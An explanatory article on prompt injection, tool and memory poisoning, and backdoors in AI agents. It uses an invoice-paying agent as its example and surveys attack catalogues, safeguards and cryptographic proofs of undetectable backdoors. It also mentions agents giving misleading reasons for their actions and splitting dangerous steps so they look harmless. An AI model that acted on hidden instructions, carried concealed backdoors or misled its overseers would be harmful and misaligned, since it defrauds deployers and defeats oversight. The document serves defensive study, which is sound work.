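# How attackers hide instructions in AI agents whose inner workings are hard to inspect

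## How an agent receives instructions, and who can see them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, and often a memory, so that the model's outputs become actions such as sending an email, editing a file, or paying a bill. Agents read much material that their owners did not write, and anyone who can add to it can try to give the agent orders. A hidden instruction is an attacker's order that reaches the model without the people responsible for the agent noticing.

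Whether they notice depends partly on opacity, which means the inability of a given person to see what an agent read, how it was trained, what it computes or why it acted. The words "a given person" matter, because an agent can be opaque to a customer and much less so to the company that made the model. Three parties come up constantly. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds or runs the agent, and the user gives it tasks. (OpenAI uses "developer" for the customers who build on its models. In these terms they are deployers.)

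### One cycle of an agent

Take a company whose accounts department runs an agent on supplier invoices. The invoices arrive by email as PDF files. The agent reads each one, compares it with the purchase order, checks its own notes on the supplier from earlier months and, if everything agrees, pays through a tool that connects to the company's bank. It has the parts that Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, list for agents in general: a model, a memory, tools that fetch information or change something, and an outside environment. One invoice goes through it like this:

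1. The deployer's software opens the text with a system prompt. This holds standing instructions, such as a rule to pay only approved suppliers, and a description in ordinary words of each tool the model may call.
2. A clerk adds the request: process this morning's invoices.
3. The software adds retrieved material, here the text of the invoice, the purchase order and the stored notes.
4. The model generates output one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a chunk of an image). The output often begins with written reasoning, the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers or acts, also called its chain of thought.
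5. If the output contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool plus details such as an account number and an amount, the software pauses the model and runs the tool.
6. The software appends the tool's result to the text and runs the model again on all of it. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

In practice retrieval and tool results overlap, since the agent usually fetches the invoice by calling a tool.

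OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide for people who run the company's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, contains the text of one complete cycle. It starts with a system message containing dates and settings, then a message that asks for a friendly tone and describes three functions. A user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model reasons that it needs a weather function, calls it with the name of the city, and gets the result, sunny and 20 degrees. The software joins these pieces end to end and passes the whole string back to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same routine for its customers, who send back the system prompt, the tools, the earlier messages and the model's encrypted reasoning with each exchange. An instruction that gets into the string at one step therefore stays there, and the model processes it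 again at every later step unless the software removes it.

### One sequence for orders and data

That string is the context window, the single sequence of tokens the model reads at each step. It does carry labels. In OpenAI's format, special tokens mark the start and end of every message, and a header gives the role of its source. The roles rank from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instruction inside them as information.

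The labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and their effect depends entirely on what the model learned about them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with an old weakness of databases. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written software ran them. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sets the command beforehand and passes the customer's entry separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the entry as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It computes the next token from all the text so far, and David C concludes that there may never be a similar solution.

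Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, locate the missing mark at the start of the computation. A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table *E*. The token at position *I* in the vocabulary gets the row *E*[*I*] wherever it occurs. The word "pay" therefore has the same embedding in the deployer's system prompt as in a stranger's invoice, and the model has to use the surrounding text to distinguish the two uses.

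Zverev and colleagues' remedy is to apply a fixed rotation *R* to data tokens only. An instruction token still enters as *E*[*I*], while the same token in data enters as *R*(*E*[*I*]), where *R* groups the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees. They trained six fairly small open-weight models with and without the rotation, on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and no examples of attacks. To make the comparison fair, the models without it had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining them. On one set of text tasks, the average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a different benchmark it fell only from 45% to 36%. Marking data in the architecture evidently helps, but it is much less effective than the database fix. Whether any scheme could separate instructions from data perfectly is a mathematical question. The method also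 needs software that knows in advance which tokens are data.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes to measure how ordinary models respond to role labels. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. Then they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the probes assigned an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when all the text was labeled as the user's. Style outweighed the labels here, and although one conversation is limited evidence, Ye and colleagues found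 the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Even if labels showed exactly who wrote which words, the invoice agent would still have to decide which of a supplier's requests to grant, because an invoice is itself a request. "Please pay within 30 days to the account below" comes from an outsider, and the agent's job is to act on it. OpenAI faces a similar problem with coding agents, which it expects to follow instructions in a project's README files. It asks the model to weigh how relevant the instruction is, how much harm it could do and how trustworthy its source is.

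### What training contributes

An agent's behaviour depends on both its context window and its weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that determine how it responds to any given text. Developers first set the weights by pretraining. A program has the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights each time to make the actual next token more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to follow instructions.

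That tendency comes from later training on example conversations and on scores that people or other programs give to the model's outputs. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. It trained the gpt-oss models to use its role labels and two tools, a web browser and a Python interpreter, and warns that the models will not work correctly without the conversation format. Models also learn the ranking of roles through training, but only partly. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*.

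An unwanted instruction can therefore reach an agent as text in its context window or as a disposition in its weights. Someone who keeps logs can find the text later, but a disposition is not stored as readable text.

### Four kinds of opacity

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) refers to agents' "black box nature to human eyes", and *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes internal states that are difficult to observe. These phrases can cover several conditions with quite different causes.

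The most ordinary gap is between what a person sees and what the model reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and found that instructions on a web page affected the model even when users couldn't see them. A PDF can also contain invisible instructions. Often an attacker doesn't need to make the text invisible, because a clerk who uses an agent to process an invoice may never open it and may read only the agent's closing message. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and some tool results, as OpenAI notes, and may not know about the deployer's instructions or which parts of a long conversation the software has dropped. This gap is the easiest to close, because people can read the text once it is displayed.

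Someone with white-box access to a model can read its weights and activations, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The weights and activations are numbers that come with no explanation of what they represent. A probe such as the one Ye and colleagues built can recover a single property from them, but only after researchers have decided what to look for and trained a classifier to find it.

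A model's training history is hidden in a different way, because the weights contain no list of the examples that shaped them. A company that downloads gpt-oss can inspect every weight but can't learn from them which documents OpenAI used. The developer has records, but they cover far more text than its staff could read, and strangers wrote much of that text.

Developers of closed models mostly withhold the model's written reasoning, where a deployer might look to find out why an agent made a payment. OpenAI says it does this because the reasoning may contain content that breaches its policies and because competitors could profit from it. According to OpenAI's current documentation, customers cannot see reasoning tokens, though the tokens take up room in the context window and appear on the bill. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for Claude, no setting returns the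 raw reasoning. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default. Customers do get an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request, so a deployer's own software carries part of the agent's context that the deployer cannot read. With open-weight models, whoever hosts the model can see the raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how the host can pass it on.

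Even full access to the agent's written reasoning may not show why it made the payment, because the agent generates that reasoning token by token, like the rest of its output, and nothing in that process guarantees that it accurately describes the underlying computation.

The table below shows roughly what each party can see when an agent runs on a closed model in the developer's data centre. The rows for auditors and attackers describe common arrangements, but contracts differ.

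| | Text the model reads | Weights and activations | Training history | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own messages, replies, some tool results | No | No | A summary at most |
| Deployer | Nearly all, except any system messages the developer adds | No | What the developer publishes, plus any fine-tuning data of its own | A summary or nothing |
| Developer | Traffic on its servers, if it keeps it | Yes, as numbers | Yes, in records too large to read through | Yes |
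| Outside auditor | Logs and test access that the others grant | Rarely | What the developer publishes or discloses | Usually a summary |
| Attacker | What the attacker planted | No | Own planted examples, if any | No |

An open-weight model gives the deployer, the auditor and the attacker white-box access to the model, but not to the running agent's inbox or memory. An attacker can then test attacks on a private copy. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by the access they have during an attack, not while preparing it, so an "external" attacker in their scheme may know the model's exact weights.

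### The attacks and their names

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the agent, as when a customer gets a support chatbot to disclose internal data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in material that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They described attackers who leave the text on a page that a search is likely to bring up and attackers who send it out, for instance by email. David C gives an example similar to the invoice agent, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

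Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect injection by whether the attacker is the end user or whoever supplies the outside material. This distinction is harder to apply when the clerk copies a paragraph from a supplier's email into the request and the paragraph contains a planted instruction. Greshake and colleagues count this as a way of delivering an indirect injection, whereas Kim and colleagues class adding malicious text to otherwise benign user input as direct. The indirect label fits better here, because the clerk is the victim and the task is the clerk's own.

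Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data to change what the model learns. The change may affect everything the model does, or it may be a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model or in part of an agent that stays dormant until a trigger activates it. The trigger is an input or condition, such as a phrase or a date. Greshake and colleagues saw similarities between backdoors and their own attack, indirect injection, but pointed out that indirect injection takes less skill and money and almost no control over the model.

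Attacks that don't involve backdoors in a model's weights can also lie dormant. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, catalogued 284 attacks from 98 sources and found that insertion and activation often happen at different times and in different components. For example, an instruction hidden in a March invoice can end up in the agent's notes and affect its behavior in June, when nobody has the invoice open.

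Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Studies define success differently, so their rates may not be directly comparable. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent had uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Zverev and colleagues counted outputs that broke the original instruction, whether or not the agent took any further action. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. If each fraudulent invoice has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting at least one payment. A rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may also be a poor guide to how often an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, would succeed.

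### Where an instruction could enter the invoice agent

Most of the places in the cycle where text enters are places where somebody other than the deployer can write.

- The invoice and the email that carries it. Anyone who knows the address can send one, and the order may sit in text or in an image that the clerk never looks at.
- The clerk's request, through pasted text. A dishonest clerk could also inject an order directly.
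- The descriptions of the tools. If an outside firm supplies the PDF reader, that firm wrote the words that tell the model what the reader does, and these stand near the top of the context window beside the deployer's own rules. Kim and colleagues call the abuse of this position tool poisoning.
- The results of tool calls. A lookup on a supplier's website, say, brings in whatever the site's owner has put there.
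- The agent's memory. An attacker might reach the stored notes by breaking in, or might get the agent to write the note itself while it processes an earlier invoice.
- The training data, whether the developer's or the deployer's own collection of past invoices for fine-tuning. The trigger for a backdoor could then be an unremarkable feature of an invoice.

An attacker can also steal from this agent without giving it any instructions, by sending an invoice with the right logo and amount but the wrong bank account. The false account number is data, and Kim and colleagues list attacker-supplied financial values as a separate route from injection. Fraudsters have long used the same trick on human clerks. An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data could still pay the invoice.

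## What surveys of agent security say about opacity

A false account number on an invoice could fool an agent even if people could inspect its every computation. Other attacks seem to depend on what people cannot see. In a survey first posted in October 2025 and later revised, Chhabra and colleagues write that attackers can use agents' black-box nature, their training methods and interpretations of their inner logic to hide instructions in images, sounds or videos. They add that conventional filters are too general to catch such attacks.

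### One claim and its source

The only paper Chhabra and colleagues cite for the claim is *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), in which Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues blended instructions into pictures and audio clips and got two open-source chatbots to follow them. This supports the claim for images and sounds, but the experiments did not include video. Chhabra and colleagues themselves later discuss video as a possible weakness of future agents, reasoning that a video breaks down into still images. The chatbots also had no tools, so the experiments don't show an agent acting on a hidden instruction.

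The part about black boxes fits the source badly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed an attacker with white-box access, who uses the model's weights to calculate how to alter the image. The user could see only part of what was going on, but the researchers did not try to make the alterations invisible, and in one of their two attacks the chatbot's first reply contained the planted instruction. They did not change the models' training. They also tested no filters, so the source doesn't support the remark about filters, although a filter that reads only text would miss an instruction that doesn't arrive as text.

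The experiments do support the narrower claim that someone with full access to a model can put an instruction into a picture or recording where a user may not recognise it.

### Opacity as a problem for defenders

Deng and colleagues, who reviewed papers from January 2022 to April 2024, treat opacity as a difficulty for defenders. They organise threats to agents around four "knowledge gaps": unpredictable user inputs, complex internal execution, varied operating environments and dealings with untrusted outsiders. Opacity falls under complex internal execution. An agent reformats prompts, makes plans and calls tools in a long loop, and many of its intermediate states are implicit, so people may notice a security problem late or not at all. Deng and colleagues conclude that the field needs ways to audit what happens inside a single agent.

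This claim is easier to defend than the one about images and sounds, because it doesn't require the attacker to exploit anything. But the gap covers things that are not equally visible. The deployer can log how its own software reformats the prompt and runs the tools, while the model's computation stays unreadable even with perfect logs. The gap also mixes attacks with accidents. Deng and colleagues link it to the agent's "brain", among other areas, and the papers they list there include studies of hallucination and degraded performance that involve no attacker. They mention indirect prompt injection under the fourth gap, which concerns misplaced trust in outside parties.

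Chhabra and colleagues argue that attacks are hard for defenders to trace through chains of agents that belong to different organisations. Each organisation keeps its own logs under its own rules, so nobody holds a complete record. Once a model has processed a piece of text, the text survives only as a pattern spread across many activations, with no label identifying its source. Ordinary software can carry such labels along with the data, a technique called taint tracking, but they consider it infeasible inside a language model. An attacker could plant an instruction in one firm's agent, let another firm's agent do the damage, and leave little evidence connecting the two.

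Kim and colleagues describe research systems that work around part of this problem by replacing untrusted data with a variable that hides its contents. The surrounding software can then track the data without any information about the model's internals. These systems are slower and subject to "label creep", in which cautious labels spread until the agent can do hardly anything. They also don't provide the missing shared log, but that is a matter of contracts and record-keeping more than of neural networks.

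### What attackers can see

Most attack research does not assume privileged access to the model, which suggests that attackers don't succeed by understanding models better than defenders do. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers, including 77 threat papers that state what access the attacker has. Of these 77, 51.9% assume black-box access, and 27.3% assume no access to the model at all, as when someone posts a web page and waits for an agent to read it. Another 15.6% assume white-box access, as in the image experiments, and the remaining 5.2% assume partial knowledge, such as a copy of the system prompt.

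In roughly four out of five of these papers, the attacker can't see inside the model, so keeping its weights secret is evidently weak protection against such attacks. Opacity can still be harmful, because these attackers may benefit when the deployer can't see inside the model either.

Shahriar and colleagues read the pattern as evidence that attackers can compromise agents without special privileges. They also warn that black-box attacks are convenient to study because they require no weights or training equipment. The percentages are a poor guide to how often a black-box attacker would succeed, because they count what papers assume, and papers about failed attacks are much less likely to be published.

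### A catalogue of attacks and safeguards

The most systematic count is by Truong-Le and colleagues (2026). They searched for papers, followed citations forwards and backwards, and added security advisories and incident reports, with a cut-off in July 2026. From 186 candidates they kept 98 sources that gave enough technical detail to identify a particular attack or safeguard. Two people coded the sources independently, and a resolver settled disagreements by going back to the documents.

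Any such count depends on what counts as one attack. Truong-Le and colleagues count an instruction in an email and the same kind of instruction on a web page as one attack, because both exploit the mixing of instructions and data. They count two attacks in the same file separately if one relies on the model obeying a sentence and the other on the computer running a program. Using this rule, they counted 284 attacks and sorted them by mechanism into eight classes, none of which is defined by opacity. The largest class is abuse of tools and tool descriptions with 70 attacks, followed by prompt injection with 57 and malicious skills and other supplied components with 51. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The other classes are memory and retrieval poisoning (34), attacks through computer use and coding (24), backdoors (19),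 attacks between agents (18) and manipulation of goals and plans (11).

They counted safeguards in the same way and found 452. Then they recorded every case in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack, which gave 660 pairs. In 382 of these (57.9%), nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack. Of the 278 tested pairs, 32 were graded "strong", meaning that the safeguard addressed the core of the attack and left little of it working under the conditions tested. Another 107 were graded "partial" and 139 "limited".

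An untested safeguard may still work. The 660 pairs are a tiny part of the 128,368 possible combinations, but most of those would make no sense to test, since an email filter, for example, has nothing to do with a backdoor in a model's weights. The figures cover only what researchers have checked, and half of the pairs they checked got the lowest grade.

The types of safeguard matter more for opacity, because about 86% of the safeguards try to keep malicious material out (247) or detect it (141), and both generally require a person or a system to recognise an attack. Another 48 are for containment, which limits the damage whether or not anyone notices the attack. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and 2 help an organisation recover after an incident.

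### Attacks planted now and activated later

Truong-Le and colleagues also recorded where each attack enters an agent and what triggers it. These are the most common combinations they list, and an attack can fall under more than one.

| Where the attacker puts it | When it takes effect | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | When the agent chooses or calls the tool | 33 |
| Web pages, emails and other outside content | As soon as the agent processes it | 28 |
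| Skill package | When its code runs or builds | 22 |
| Tool output | As soon as the agent processes it | 18 |
| Message between agents | As it passes from agent to agent | 16 |
| Prompt or context | As soon as the agent processes it | 14 |
| Model weights, adapters or templates | When a trigger appears | 13 |
| Skill package | When the agent installs, loads or updates it | 11 |
| Memory | When the agent recalls the entry | 10 |

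Delayed activation is common in some classes of attack and rare in others. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 take effect when the agent later fetches the poisoned entry, while 52 of the 57 prompt injections work as soon as the agent processes the text. All 19 backdoors wait for a trigger, but Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that this is more or less true by definition. The delay may also be short, since an agent can read a poisoned tool description and call the tool seconds later.

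A test that covers a single exchange will miss many of the delayed attacks, but delay is different from opacity. The note that a malicious March invoice leaves in the invoice agent's memory is plain text in April and May, and anyone with access could read it, though they have no reason to. In the table, only the row for weights, adapters and templates clearly includes material nobody can read, and even there the templates are text. Most of the other rows involve words or code that somebody could read, although outside content can include images.

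Someone can open a malicious skill file and still miss the attack, because the file can look like ordinary documentation. A scanner that searches for harmful code may find none, because the harm comes from the written instructions to the agent. Truong-Le and colleagues want tools that can tell documentation from instructions and flag skills that request more permissions than their stated purpose requires.

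### What six agents had in place

Most of the safeguards in these counts come from research papers. Kim and colleagues examined particular releases of six open-source agents to see which safeguards working products contain. Three write code (Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) and three operate websites (Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern).

The coding agents mainly restrict actions. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no access to the network or to anything outside the working directory. The user has to approve any command that runs outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI keeps lists of allowed and forbidden commands and asks the user about all others. OpenHands has the model attach a risk score to each tool call and requires the user's consent for high-risk calls. But a hidden instruction that influences the model's choice of action might also influence the score.

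Because their input may be unsafe, web agents block certain sites, strip some elements from pages, and hide passwords and similar secrets from the model. Nanobrowser also divides the work between a planner and a navigator with different permissions, so that an attacker who takes over the navigator can't directly change the plan.

All six agents kept logs, but none automatically searched them for suspicious behaviour or tracked how untrusted data influenced tool calls. A deployer could often have worked out afterwards what an agent did, provided that someone read the logs. Kim and colleagues stress that the developers keep changing these products, so individual gaps may have closed since. They also note that logging intermediate reasoning makes detection easier but takes more storage and exposes more private data.

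### Which open challenges depend on opacity

Chhabra and colleagues end with seven open challenges: security over long tasks, security among multiple agents, better benchmarks, tracing decisions, adaptive attacks, agents in the physical world, and the interface between people and agents. Opacity contributes to four of them. The other three would mostly remain if models were transparent. For example, a laser can make a vehicle's sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there, even if the vehicle's makers understand its software completely.

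**Latent misbehaviour over long tasks.** Chhabra and colleagues worry about backdoors like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which survived safety training. A short audit probably won't include the trigger, and nobody can find the behaviour by reading the weights. This is the challenge that depends most directly on opacity. Current tests are also badly suited to more visible delayed attacks. Of the 25 benchmark papers that Shahriar and colleagues examined, one covers persistent memory and none covers messages between agents. A benchmark that wipes the agent's context after every task can't detect a poisoned memory, even if the memory is readable.

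Operators would like to trace an agent's decision to its training data, its earlier states or particular parts of the model. For models that only answer questions, researchers can use influence analysis to estimate which training examples affected an output. Chhabra and colleagues suggest extending this method to agents, but the opacity of weights and training history makes that difficult. Truong-Le and colleagues call for something more attainable, detectors that combine evidence from the context, memory, tool calls and messages so that an investigator can follow an attacker's input through to the harmful action. For the invoice agent, this would mean finding the email that led to the payment. Such tracing requires good records but no understanding of the model's computation.

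Chhabra and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks had a 50% success rate against eight defences. Opacity contributes because no one can tell by inspecting a model which inputs would defeat it. Defenders have to search for those inputs by attacking their own system, and a search that finds none may have been too weak. Rules that people can read also fail. Kim and colleagues describe a rule in AutoGPT, another open-source agent, that checked only the beginning of each command, so an attacker could attach further commands to a permitted one.

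**Users may approve actions they cannot check.** An attacker can talk a user into approving something unsafe, and a long record of an agent's actions can wear the user out. Chhabra and colleagues call for summaries and audit tools that let people verify what an agent has done. Kim and colleagues also find that users get worn out, and add that approval prompts often assume more knowledge of security than users have. Truong-Le and colleagues note that an agent may give a misleading reason for an action, or split a dangerous action into several steps that look harmless.

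AutoGPT used to pass text from web pages to the operator's terminal without removing invisible codes that make the terminal move the cursor or clear the display. A malicious page could therefore hide a command, or fake the output that the operator relied on when deciding whether to approve an action. This ordinary kind of opacity, between a person and a screen, made human approval worth very little. The developers added a filter, which Kim and colleagues consider incomplete.

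The later surveys emphasise other problems. Truong-Le and colleagues propose seven research directions, including common reporting standards, realistic benchmarks, tools that change after someone has reviewed them, and recovery from attacks. None of the seven is about finding better ways to look inside a model. They also point out that a digital signature proves where a component came from, but not that it behaves safely. Kim and colleagues close by calling for realistic evaluation, defences that don't undermine each other, standards for agents' identities and permissions, and a better balance between security and usability.

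Some of this difference comes from scope, because Kim and colleagues write about whole systems and leave out attacks on model internals, such as reconstructing private data from a model. Shahriar and colleagues do raise an internal problem, which is that models' refusal of harmful requests weakens as the context grows longer. Researchers have shown this weakening and found a pattern in models' activations that controls refusal. But they used artificially lengthened prompts, and nobody has yet tracked the refusal signal through the stages of a running agent, though Shahriar and colleagues think it could be done.

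### How far to trust the counts

None of these numbers measures how often attackers use a method or how much harm it does. A class of attack can be large because it is dangerous, or because it is new and easy to write papers about. The ranking also depends on whether attacks or papers are counted. In the catalogue by Truong-Le and colleagues, tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection appears in 38 papers and tool attacks in 21. Shahriar and colleagues sort attacks by entry point, and the largest group, which enters through the user's query and the system prompt, accounts for 56.8% of the papers they could classify. They suspect this is partly because that route is convenient to test, as it requires no tools or memory.

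Success rates are also hard to compare. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, and 93 of them appear in only one paper. Even within a single experiment, the rate depends on what counts as success. In a set of tests called WASP, the attack diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases but achieved the attacker's final goal in only 16.7%. Agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all draw on the same pool of experiments and some cite each other. Truong-Le and colleagues, for example, cite both Chhabra and colleagues and Kim and colleagues.

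Truong-Le and colleagues are unusually open about how much their own count depends on judgement. Before the resolver stepped in, one coder had recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, with only 164 in common out of 367 distinct records. On the 159 shared records where both had assigned a class, they agreed 78.6% of the time. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

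κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.75 for attack class, which is good. The coders agreed on what a safeguard directly protects in 40.9% of records, with a kappa of 0.37. They agreed 88.8% of the time on whether a source contained evidence of an attack, but kappa was only 0.28 because nearly all the sources contained some.

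The eight classes therefore seem fairly reliable, at least for attacks that both coders noticed. The total of 284 is less certain, since another pair of readers might split or merge the records differently. The finding that 32 of 278 tested pairs have strong coverage is harder to assess, because Truong-Le and colleagues give no agreement figures for the grades of strong, partial and limited.

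## Mathematical results on what can be hidden from inspection

Mathematical proofs show that, for certain kinds of model, a patient inspector with full access would not always find what an attacker had hidden. Counting published attacks could not settle this. The proofs borrow from cryptography and make two assumptions. The first is that computers cannot solve certain problems quickly, and cryptographers have relied on similar assumptions for decades. The second is that the attacker controls a particular step in making the model. For language models, the second assumption is usually more doubtful.

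### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, a program that takes an applicant's details and approves or rejects the loan. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on old applications it held back. But this check covers few rare inputs, so it could miss a backdoor that would let the firm get any loan approved, say by altering the last few digits of the amount.

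In their definition, an honest training algorithm called Train takes labelled examples and returns a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1. A dishonest firm runs a different algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key. A companion algorithm, Activate, takes an input *x* and the key and returns a slightly altered input *x*′ for which

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*), with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ γ

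Here γ limits the size of the alteration. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test *A* can tell the products of Backdoor from the products of Train. If *A* outputs 1 when it classes a model as suspicious, this means that

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligible: it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any similar fraction as the security parameter *n* grows. (The security parameter is roughly the length of the key.) An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Trying every possible key doesn't qualify.

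The definition of an undetectable backdoor has a black-box version, in which the inspector can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which the inspector can also see every weight. The attacker built the model and has full access in both. The definition compares the backdoored model with what a particular honest training algorithm would have produced, so the same backdoor could be undetectable when compared with one training method's output and obvious when compared with another's.

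### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that anyone could find by reading the network. The firm takes an ordinary network and adds a piece beside it that computes a checksum. The firm divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The added piece checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative numbers. If all *n* results match the secret bits, the sign of one chosen input number determines the answer. Otherwise, the original network answers.

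An input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for *n* = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰, so ordinary testing will almost never set off the backdoor. To set it off, someone who has the secret bits needs to flip at most one sign per group, plus the sign that determines the answer. But anyone who inspects the network can read the bits, and someone who collects enough altered inputs could also work them out.

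The stronger construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a signing key, which can produce a valid signature for any message, and a verification key, which can check signatures but not make them. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the message specifies. The model contains only the verification key, so reading the model doesn't let anyone use the backdoor. Collecting altered inputs doesn't help either, because each signature fits only its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

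An inspector could detect a difference from outside only by finding an input on which the two models disagree, which would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as does most of cryptography. An inspector with white-box access might well notice a signature checker attached to the network, but still couldn't trigger it.

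Further training may not remove the checker. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. The checker rejects every input the client can produce, and in most natural versions small changes to its weights don't alter that answer, so training leaves them unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a firm can make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote, since changing a single weight can alter at most one vote.

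The construction works with any classifier, so in principle it is not very far from applying to a language model. But a signature is a long random-looking string, and a sentence has no unimportant last digits to hide it in. The attacker also has to edit the model itself. A dishonest developer or someone who redistributes altered weights could do that, but a stranger who sends the agent an invoice could not.

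### A backdoor in the random numbers

To get a backdoor that survives white-box inspection, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a much simpler kind of network, trained with a method called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer. Each unit *i* in that layer has a random list of numbers *g*ᵢ and a random offset *b*ᵢ, and computes

φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training never changes these random numbers. It only sets the weights with which the network adds up the units, and the sign of the total is the answer.

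An honest firm draws each *g*ᵢ from the normal distribution. A dishonest firm picks a secret list *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign too, which flips the answer unless the total was very close to zero.

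The inspector has all the weights, but to detect the backdoor, they would have to notice that the random numbers cluster along one unknown direction in a high-dimensional space. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any efficient way to detect this clustering would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

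The firm runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. A client who demanded proof that the firm had carried out the training correctly could still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also supplied or checked the randomness. However, this backdoor is easy to copy. Activate always adds the same *k*, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the alteration can find *k* by subtraction and use the backdoor on any input.

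The network in this result is much simpler than a language model, which has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar theorem for another one-layer network, but they call the construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights could survive the training that normally follows.

### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

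*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation turns a program into one that does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The result requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

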